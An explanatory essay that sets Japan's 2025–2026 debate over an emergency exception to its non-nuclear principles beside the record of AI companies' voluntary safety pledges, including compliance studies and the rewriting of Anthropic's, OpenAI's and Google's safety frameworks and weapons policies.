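In February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, former prime minister Shinzo Abe said on television that Japan should discuss nuclear sharing and stop treating it as taboo. *Non-nuclear Three Principles Divide LDP and JIP* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that in 2006 he had already approved of discussing nuclear deterrence. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, rejected Abe's proposal, citing the non-nuclear principles.

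Sanae Takaichi, then Kishida's economic security minister, called the third principle unrealistic in a 2024 book. She also disclosed that, while the government was drafting the National Security Strategy of December 2022, she had asked for the promise to "uphold" the principles to be deleted, but it stayed in. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk relays this from the Sankei newspaper in *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款* (2026) ("Japan considers adding an emergency exception"). Before taking office, Takaichi also asked whether Japan would have to turn away a nuclear-armed American warship even when Japanese lives were at risk, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Refrains from Denying Revision of Nonnuclear Principles* (2026).

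Her predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, had held similar views. According to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, a reporter at a press conference in Hiroshima in August 2025 reminded him that he had once called for Japan to consider nuclear sharing and the introduction of nuclear weapons. Like Abe, Ishiba left the principles unchanged while in office.

Earlier prime ministers had routinely affirmed the principles when asked. Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, avoided a clear answer on 11 November when a member of the House of Representatives Budget Committee asked whether the revised security documents would still promise to uphold them. A draft opinion before Fukuoka's city assembly cites this exchange as the reason for its concern.

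On 18 December an official responsible for security policy in her office told reporters off the record that Japan should have nuclear weapons because it could ultimately rely only on itself. News organisations decided the remark was too important to keep private. According to a petition to Tottori's prefectural assembly, the official also said that Japan could not get such weapons quickly, as if from a convenience store, and that keeping American deterrence was more realistic.

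The next day Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara reaffirmed the principles and ruled out nuclear sharing, which he said was incompatible with them and with domestic law. Gen Nakatani, a former LDP defence minister, called the official's remark "outrageous", and the leader of Komeito said it was grounds for dismissal (Jiji Press). The government quickly disowned this challenge to the first principle, which is backed by a statute and a treaty, but gave no such assurance about the future wording of the third.

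### What the LDP left to its coalition partner

The LDP published its proposals for the new security documents on 11 June 2026, and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party (JIP, or Nippon Ishin no Kai), completed its own on 17 June. *News Paper* (2026), the newsletter of the Japanese peace group フォーラム平和・人権・環境, gives both dates. The LDP left the third principle out of its text. The JIP called for a "realistic review" of the principle and proposed that Japan consult the United States and take "necessary measures" to make extended deterrence more effective.

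The difference between the parties may have been smaller than it looked. A JIP source told the Mainichi Shimbun that the Prime Minister's Office had asked the party to "go a step further", because the LDP had too much baggage to say certain things itself. The newspaper also reported that senior JIP figures had secretly discussed the wording with Kazuhisa Shimada, a former senior defence ministry official, and adopted his views almost word for word. A JIP official said the party had kept in close touch with people around the prime minister, including Kihara. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) relays the Mainichi's account.

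Komeito had given LDP leaders a reason to keep old restraints. If the account is right, its replacement did the opposite by letting a prime minister test a change that her own party had not endorsed.

### August's speeches and October's answer

At the Hiroshima ceremony on 6 August, Takaichi said that Japan "upholds the three nonnuclear principles" and had a mission to keep working for a world without nuclear weapons. Junya Ogawa, leader of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance, complained that she had "merely described the current situation" (Jiji Press' *Opposition Leaders Voice Concerns over Takaichi’s Hiroshima Address* (2026)). The difference is subtle, but Naoto Kan had pledged in 2011 to maintain the principles, while Takaichi described present policy without committing to keep it.

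GetHiroshima's *81 Years On* (2026), a local English-language account, found that Prime Minister Takaichi's Hiroshima speech stayed close to her predecessors' language. Three days later in Nagasaki, she said that Japan "remains firmly committed" to the principles, according to the official translation, *Address by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the Nagasaki Peace Memorial Ceremony*.

Prime Minister Takaichi's answers to reporters are better evidence than the grammar of a speech. In Hiroshima she would not say whether the government would amend the principles, and repeated that it was maintaining them "as a policy direction". When atomic bomb survivors gave her a written request that called a revision intolerable, she gave the same answer. In Nagasaki she declined to speculate about the documents' wording but said the policy was unchanged, according to the transcript in *Prime Minister Takaichi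 Spoke to the Press Regarding Her Attendance*. Her refusal to speculate was compatible with her statement that the policy was unchanged, because the current policy could stand until the cabinet adopted new documents.

On 14 October Shinichi Isa, a Komeito member, asked Takaichi the question again in the House Budget Committee. She said there was "still room for discussion" about the wording. The Nikkei newspaper took this to mean that she might leave the principles unchanged and revise the text around them (Xinhua). The disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki reached a similar conclusion in *非核三原則と原潜* (2026) ("The non-nuclear principles and nuclear submarines"). He wrote that Takaichi had rejected both a Japanese bomb and nuclear sharing, so the only question left was whether American ships carrying nuclear weapons might one day call at Japanese ports.

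### An exception that needs no vote in the Diet

The Sankei had reported a week earlier that officials were proposing an emergency exception. By 5 November Kyodo News was calling this the leading option, according to Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). Under this option, the government would keep all three principles but state in the National Security Strategy that Japan might let nuclear weapons in during an emergency. The addition would draw on Katsuya Okada's 2010 answer that a government facing such a crisis would have to decide and then explain itself to the public.

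Every government since 2010 has accepted that answer, and Takaichi has said she does too. The Nagasaki broadcaster NCC reported in November 2026 that a senior official nevertheless asked how long Japan should go on calling it "the Okada answer" and wanted the documents to state the position in the present government's own words. On this view, the change would only put an existing policy in writing.

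But the change would give the exception more authority. Okada spoke as one minister in a committee, while the whole cabinet adopts the Strategy, and its current text promises to uphold the principles without mentioning emergencies. Officials and military planners also work from the Strategy, so including the exception there could lead them to make preparations that Okada's answer never prompted.

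The final text might also allow more than Okada described. He spoke only of a ship making a temporary port call, while the senior official quoted in Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) spoke more generally of allowing nuclear weapons into the country. Depending on the wording, that could include aircraft or warheads stored on land. The text might also drop Okada's condition that the government explain its decision to the public.

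None of this requires the Diet to repeal anything, because the Strategy is a cabinet decision. The House of Representatives' 1971 resolution would remain on the record unchanged, as the 1969 resolution on space did. The government could even say it still observed the resolution, which does not define "introduction" or mention emergencies.

A motion submitted to the assembly of Nakano, a ward of Tokyo, in March 2026 argues that no single cabinet may change a principle the Diet adopted unanimously. This is legally wrong, and the 1971 vote was unanimous only among the members who attended. But Takeo Miki and Takeo Fukuda made a similar political claim as prime ministers in the 1970s.

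The cabinet may also remove the principles from a second document. The preamble to Japan's rules on arms exports says that the country has observed the principles and has avoided becoming a military power that threatens others. Kyodo reported on 17 November that the government planned to delete both statements and have the cabinet approve the new text alongside the security documents. The government saw no direct connection between the principles and arms exports (Newtalk). A government source also told the Asahi Shimbun that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited a government that wanted to export more. Some in the ruling party worried that the deletion would suggest the government took the principles lightly (Xinhua).

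The deletion would remove one of the places where the government routinely repeats its promise. It would not permit anything new, because the preamble does not regulate nuclear weapons.

The cabinet had not decided by 6 December. Takayuki Kobayashi, the LDP's policy chief, said in a televised debate that day that the government had not ruled out writing in an exception. The policy chief of the opposition Democratic Party for the People said Japan should uphold the principles, and the Communist Party's policy chief called an exception absolutely unacceptable, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The LDP and JIP had begun working-level talks on the documents on 10 November. Jiji Press expected the government to consider those talks and the views of an expert panel before deciding (*Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies*).

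### Would an exception make deterrence more credible?

Supporters of stating the exception in advance point to China's growing nuclear arsenal. They argue that if Japan might refuse an American ship in a crisis, an adversary could doubt that the United States would be able to use its weapons to defend Japan. An advance statement would also let the two governments plan in peacetime. Members of the government's expert panel worried that Japan and the United States had not consulted enough about how American nuclear forces would operate, so nobody could be sure they would work in an emergency. The allies would still have to settle the conditions for a port call and what to tell the local governments of port cities. This case appears in Newtalk's summary of the Sankei report of 8 October, which also mentions that some people in the ruling parties were wary of it.

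The United States is developing a nuclear-armed, submarine-launched cruise missile with an estimated range of 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres. The Mainichi reported that deployment is expected after 2032 and that submarines carrying the missile could operate around Japan and call at Yokosuka. Ordinary naval visits could then conflict with the third principle, as they did before the early 1990s.

An emergency exception would not solve this problem, though, because a routine visit is not an emergency. If the United States still refused to say which submarines were armed, the Japanese government would again have to choose, as it did in the Cold War, between excluding port calls from "introduction" and assuring the public of something it could not check.

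The city assembly of Kofu, west of Tokyo, disputes the military argument in an opinion. It says the United States relies mainly on submarines and bombers that can strike from far away, so its deterrent doesn't weaken if those forces stay out of Japanese ports. This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs weapons in port. It is a less complete answer to supporters of changing the policy who worry about a damaged ship or a submarine needing supplies during a war, but they have not shown that such a case is likely enough to justify a change now.

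A Foreign Ministry official told the Sankei that the risks of revising the principle outweighed the benefits, given how other countries would react. A mid-ranking LDP member told the same newspaper that revising it would mean almost nothing in practice. An editorial in Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, calls the plan an outrage that would bring a danger of nuclear war. Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of atomic bomb survivors that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, fears that Japan would become both a base for nuclear war and a target.

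Tsuyoshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor in Nagasaki, told NCC that once a government makes an exception, the exception gains power. The history of Japan's arms export ban supports his view, but nuclear exceptions might stop sooner because no industry is pressing for each further step.

On 24 November Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi announced that Japan would not attend the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, even as an observer. Asagiri (2026) argues in *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* that this decision and the proposed exception together cast doubt on Japan's commitment to nuclear abolition.

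### What the polls asked

The highest figure for public support of the principles, 76%, comes from a survey by a polling organisation that Kyodo News formed with its member newspapers. Japan Today published Kyodo's report as *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*. An NHK survey found a smaller majority. The Russian state agency Sputnik gives the most detailed account of the NHK survey, reporting that interviewers telephoned randomly selected numbers on 7 to 9 July. The poll probably took place on 7 to 9 August, because Sputnik published the results on 11 August and those August dates fall around a weekend, when NHK usually polls.

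Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports two polls that distinguish between Japan having its own nuclear weapons and reviewing the principles. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, surveyed opinion on American weapons stationed in Japan.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Jiji Press | Should Japan review the principles, particularly the third? | 46.6% keep the current policy, 28.2% review |
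| 9–12 January 2026 | Jiji Press; 2,000 adults approached, 58.5% gave valid answers | Do you agree with the official who said Japan should possess nuclear weapons? | 62.6% no, 16.7% yes |
| February 2026 | ROLES; 2,146 respondents | Do you agree with deploying US nuclear weapons in Japan? | More than half reluctant or opposed |
| June–July 2026 | Kyodo-affiliated survey; 3,000 adults approached | Should Japan uphold the principles? | 76% yes |
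| Probably August 2026 | NHK; 1,205 adults by telephone | Should Japan uphold the principles? | 59% yes, 33% no |

In every poll, more people opposed changing the policy than favored it, but the results depended on the question. Support for the current policy fell below half when Jiji drew attention to the third principle, although more people than usual may have been undecided so early in the debate. The gap between the Kyodo and NHK results is harder to explain, but it is not good evidence that support fell over the summer, because the two surveys used different samples and probably different wording.

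The Kyodo-affiliated survey also found 77% against nuclear sharing. But none of these polls covered the option the government was considering, keeping the principles but adding an exception for emergencies. Someone who wants Japan to uphold the principles could accept that option or see it as a betrayal.

### Local assemblies and the demand for a law

Local assemblies have organised much of the visible opposition. An Akahata survey found that 282 local governments, about one in six, had adopted resolutions supporting the principles by 29 January 2026 (Japan Press Weekly). The House of Councillors received nearly 300 written opinions from local assemblies between October 2025 and the end of October 2026, according to CCTV's account of Japanese reports. The two counts cover different things. Fukuoka's draft, for example, was addressed to the prime minister and two other ministers, so the House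 of Councillors would not normally have received it.

Ratopati's *Hiroshima urges Japan gov't to uphold non-nuclear principles* reports that in December 2025 Hiroshima sent the first opinion on the review from any of the city or prefectural assemblies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The law allows assemblies to send such opinions but does not oblige the government to act on them. The opinions show that concern extends well beyond the national opposition parties, though signing a statement takes an assembly little effort. According to the Kofu opinion, 1,674 of Japan's 1,718 municipalities have declared themselves non-nuclear at some point.

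Some of the opinions sent to the House of Councillors ask the Diet to make the principles law. That is unlikely under the present government. The LDP won more than two-thirds of the seats in the House of Representatives in February 2026, so no bill can pass there against its wishes. In August, Takaichi cited that election as public approval for a cut in the tax on food, but declined at the same press conference to discuss a review of the principles (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles* (2026)).

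The LDP and JIP had fewer than half the seats in the House of Councillors after the July 2025 election. The opposition could therefore pass a resolution there against the exception if enough smaller parties agreed, but the cabinet would have no legal duty to follow it.

Even a statute might not stop a government with this majority from making an exception. Under Article 59 of the constitution, two-thirds of the members voting in the House of Representatives can pass a bill that the House of Councillors has rejected, so the LDP could amend the law if its members voted together. But ministers would have to put the exception in a bill, defend its definition of an emergency in committee, and ask LDP members to vote for it on the record. The LDP left the subject out of its own proposals in June, so it might find this harder than approving a cabinet document.

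## 2023 and 2024: the first AI pledges and how well they were kept

AI developers have been making public safety promises for a little over three years, a far shorter record than Japan's. Researchers have studied the first eighteen months most closely, from the White House commitments of July 2023 to the end of 2024.

### Eight commitments to the White House

The seven companies that President Biden convened at the White House all agreed to the same short text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It contains eight commitments, and their verbs matter because they determine what would count as breaking one:

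1. "Commit to" red-teaming by staff and outsiders, who deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.
2. "Work toward" sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. "Invest in" security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. "Incent" outsiders to find and report flaws.
5. "Develop and deploy" watermarks or other ways to tell whether AI made a sound or image.
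6. "Publicly report" what models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate.
7. "Prioritize" research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. "Develop and deploy" AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

An outsider could look for the results of a pledge to "publicly report" or "develop and deploy" something. Pledges to "work toward", "invest in" or "prioritize" something are harder to check because they describe effort, and a company can truthfully claim to be working toward almost anything.

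The White House's press announcement, which AGORA reproduces, was firmer than the text of the commitments. In the announcement, the companies commit to "sharing information", whereas in the text they commit only to working toward it. They also commit in the announcement to testing their systems "before their release", a phrase missing from the red-teaming commitment.

The text also had a loophole, because commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models that surpassed GPT-4 and Claude 2. On one reading, a company could release a model slightly less powerful than the leader's without having promised to red-team it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the wording in September 2023 to cover any model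 more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies intended the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...", and the administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Japanese governments took nearly the opposite position, citing the principles' status as national policy as a reason not to pass a law.

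The clause doesn't specify which country's regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. If no such regulations ever came, the commitments would have no end date, but developers could also easily abandon them, since they had only stated an intention to keep them.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Some of these companies mostly built products on other developers' models, so promises about securing model weights had little to do with their business.

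### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

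The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more exact promise, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It also had sixteen signatories, but only nine had made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

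The Seoul text repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word, in a single sentence, as "current best practices". Its main addition was a commitment to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

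One threshold in OpenAI's framework, for example, is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Under the framework, OpenAI won't deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes this part of the framework.

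The Seoul text let signatories change their approach later if they announced the change and gave their reasons, and several developers have since rewritten their frameworks. Companies could also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

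A promise to publish a document by a set date is easy to check, and many signatories missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework, so the count is not limited to companies that published nothing. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

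By December 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published frameworks. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes none from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Of the four companies that signed after the summit, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks.

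Some companies published frameworks that left out the strongest part of the Seoul promise. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Among the original sixteen signatories, only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both. All twelve frameworks included provisions for updating the policy.

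In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem was that vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

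### How sixteen companies scored

Journalists were the first to check the White House commitments. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described shortcomings, though several people told the publication the pledges were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws.

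Wang and colleagues did the first comprehensive study. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. On each indicator, a company got one point if its own public documents showed that it met the criteria, and zero otherwise. They scored sixteen companies, for a total of 480 scores.

Two of the four researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363, about three quarters. All four then discussed the rest until they agreed. They attributed many of the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. They used information available by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks and press reports, so each company largely controlled the evidence about itself.

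The average score was about 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of AI origin | 4 | 92% |
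| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

There are two figures for weight security because the study's text gives Palantir zero for this commitment, while its table of scores gives Palantir full marks. Weight security ranks last with either figure.

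The highest and lowest scores in the table partly reflect which companies each commitment applied to. Half of the sixteen companies made no models that generate audio or images, so they automatically got full marks for watermarking. The other eight averaged 84%, which would still have put watermarking first. Companies that barely developed models got no such allowance on weight security, and several scored zero. The large developers' low scores on weight security are more worrying. Google and Amazon each met only one of the three indicators, and Meta met none.

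Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership helped a company earn two of the four information-sharing points. Those two points account for at most 7 of the 33 percentage points.

### One indicator, step by step

The indicator for sharing information with governments is based on the promise to "work toward" sharing it. To earn the point, a company had to give governments non-public information about risks, model abilities or attempts to get around safeguards. It had to do this mainly for safety, through a lasting arrangement it had actively pursued.

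Cohere and Stability AI had taken part in a US Senate forum on AI, but both got zero because they had not initiated the exchange and it was not ongoing. Google mentioned conferences and other meetings but also got zero, because it didn't make clear whether it had shared anything non-public at them. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it.

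Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point, so the average across the sixteen companies was 12.5%. Both had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly and assess the risks.

This is useful evidence of which companies had a working arrangement with the government, but it doesn't mean that fourteen companies broke their promise. A company that had spent a year trying and failing to negotiate an agreement like Anthropic's would have been working toward information sharing but would still have scored zero.

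The criteria were stricter than the pledge in at least one other case. The companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws in their AI systems, or to include those systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people who report software flaws. The study scored each option as a separate indicator. Amazon extended its programme to AI and got half marks, although it had arguably kept this pledge in full. If either option had been enough, eight companies would have passed, and the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

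Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues scored leniently because the commitments were worded so generally. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers themselves questioned whether commitments this general are meaningful.

### What public documents cannot show

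A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to report on their models and red-teaming procedures, but they had not promised to publish proof that they were meeting the other commitments. A developer may also have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, since the description could help someone steal them.

Japanese governments made the opposite assumption about American warships, taking the fact that the United States had not consulted them as proof that the ships carried no nuclear weapons. Counting silence as failure is the better rule for holding companies to account because it gives them a reason to disclose more, but silence is still weak evidence of what they were doing.

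A point is somewhat better evidence, but it also depends on the company's own account. The text of the study credited only Anthropic with a programme to detect insider threats, and did so because Anthropic's safety framework mentioned one. The researchers could not see how well the programme worked. Companies could also be generous in assessing their own compliance. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty programme towards the pledge without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

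Companies earned some of their points for things they did before the pledge. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before any company made the commitments. Adobe earned a point partly for a coalition it had launched in 2019 on labelling digital content.

It is hard to establish what the companies would have done without the pledge. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway, because a company has to tell customers what a model can do in order to sell it. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average and the September signatories 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If that is right, the pledge described what those companies were already doing more than it changed their behaviour.

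The study cannot show that the commitments caused anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that never signed. It recommends that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done, partly to show whether the promise changed their actions. Anthropic already had a web page matching each of its commitments to the actions it had taken.

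The scores are based on what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and the companies and their models have changed a great deal since.

### Later scores

Later reviewers have mostly judged whether companies' safety practices are good enough rather than whether the companies kept particular promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The highest grade for a safety framework was a B-. The highest for existential safety, which includes preventing a highly capable system from escaping human control, was a D+.

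Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI and Mistral, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, failed, as did the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The reviewers applied their own standards, so these grades don't show that companies became less faithful to their promises after 2024.

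The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though customers can then add the safety controls they need. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had only public information about them.

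The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

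## 2024 to 2026: how developers rewrote their own safety promises

A promise to pause is the most demanding kind a developer has made, because keeping it could put the developer months behind a competitor. Promises to test a model or publish a report are much less demanding. Anthropic and OpenAI have left earlier versions of their safety frameworks online, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

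### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

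The first major rewrite, in October 2024, kept this promise but relaxed the testing behind it. Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required evidence that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the company's best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The rewrite also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

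Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, and states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
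- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that prompted the change. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

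Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement the same day. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The US government had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, one company might be unable to build some future safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

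The new version added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must both approve any report in which the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outside reviewers must examine any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. The company also sets public safety goals but describes them as "not hard commitments".

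Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. The July 2026 edition of the policy lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July.

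### OpenAI's framework and the clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. It rated models from "low" to "critical" on four kinds of danger, before and after safeguards. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced much of this system.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
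| Developing it further | Only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Persuasion | One of the four dangers OpenAI tracks | Outside the framework, under rules on how people may use its products |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
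| Safety drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards on three conditions |

OpenAI explained that more capable models would need safeguards planned in advance, and that more frequent releases required faster, automated tests. It also called "flawed" an old method in which staff checked safeguards by repeating the tests for dangerous abilities on the model with its safeguards in place. Presumably the problem was that a model can refuse during a test and still comply with a determined user. OpenAI said the danger of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society.

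The clause about rivals applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguard requirements in that area, but only if it judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

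Fortune (2025) reported the day after the new framework's date that critics, including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause. It also reported criticism that testing for disinformation risks had gone from mandatory to voluntary. The three conditions partly address the fear of a race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the first one. Outside the clause, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that competitors' models already pose when it judges whether the safeguards on an ordinary release are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly.

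GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, like OpenAI, indicate in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models.

Like the emergency exception that Japan's cabinet is considering, OpenAI's clause keeps a rule but states in advance when the promiser might depart from it. It is more exact than Katsuya Okada's 2010 answer because it specifies the triggering event and sets conditions.

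Fewer people have to approve a change to OpenAI's framework than a change to Anthropic's policy. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but the decision does not need its prior approval. The 2025 version includes a twelve-point change log, so readers could see most of what had changed, but neither version requires OpenAI to give the public advance notice of changes.

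### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its promise before either framework existed. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without that list. In its place, the company promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help governments with national security.

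Human Rights Watch objected that the decision showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law. The president of a union of Google workers complained that the company had not consulted its employees, whose protests had helped produce the pledge. The announcement carried the names of Hassabis and Manyika, which is the best public evidence of who backed the decision. Google gave the public no notice before publishing the new principles, whereas Japanese newspapers have been reporting on the possible emergency exception for about two months.

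Google replaced a ban with a general standard and stated no condition for restoring the ban. An outsider could have checked the old pledge by asking what a product was mainly for. It is much harder to show that a weapons contract violates a promise of appropriate oversight.

The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, which is strong evidence that a company will sometimes give up business to keep a restraint.

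Those limits still allow a great deal. Reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the war on Iran. Amodei did not know how the military had used the model, but said the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### What the July 2026 review measured

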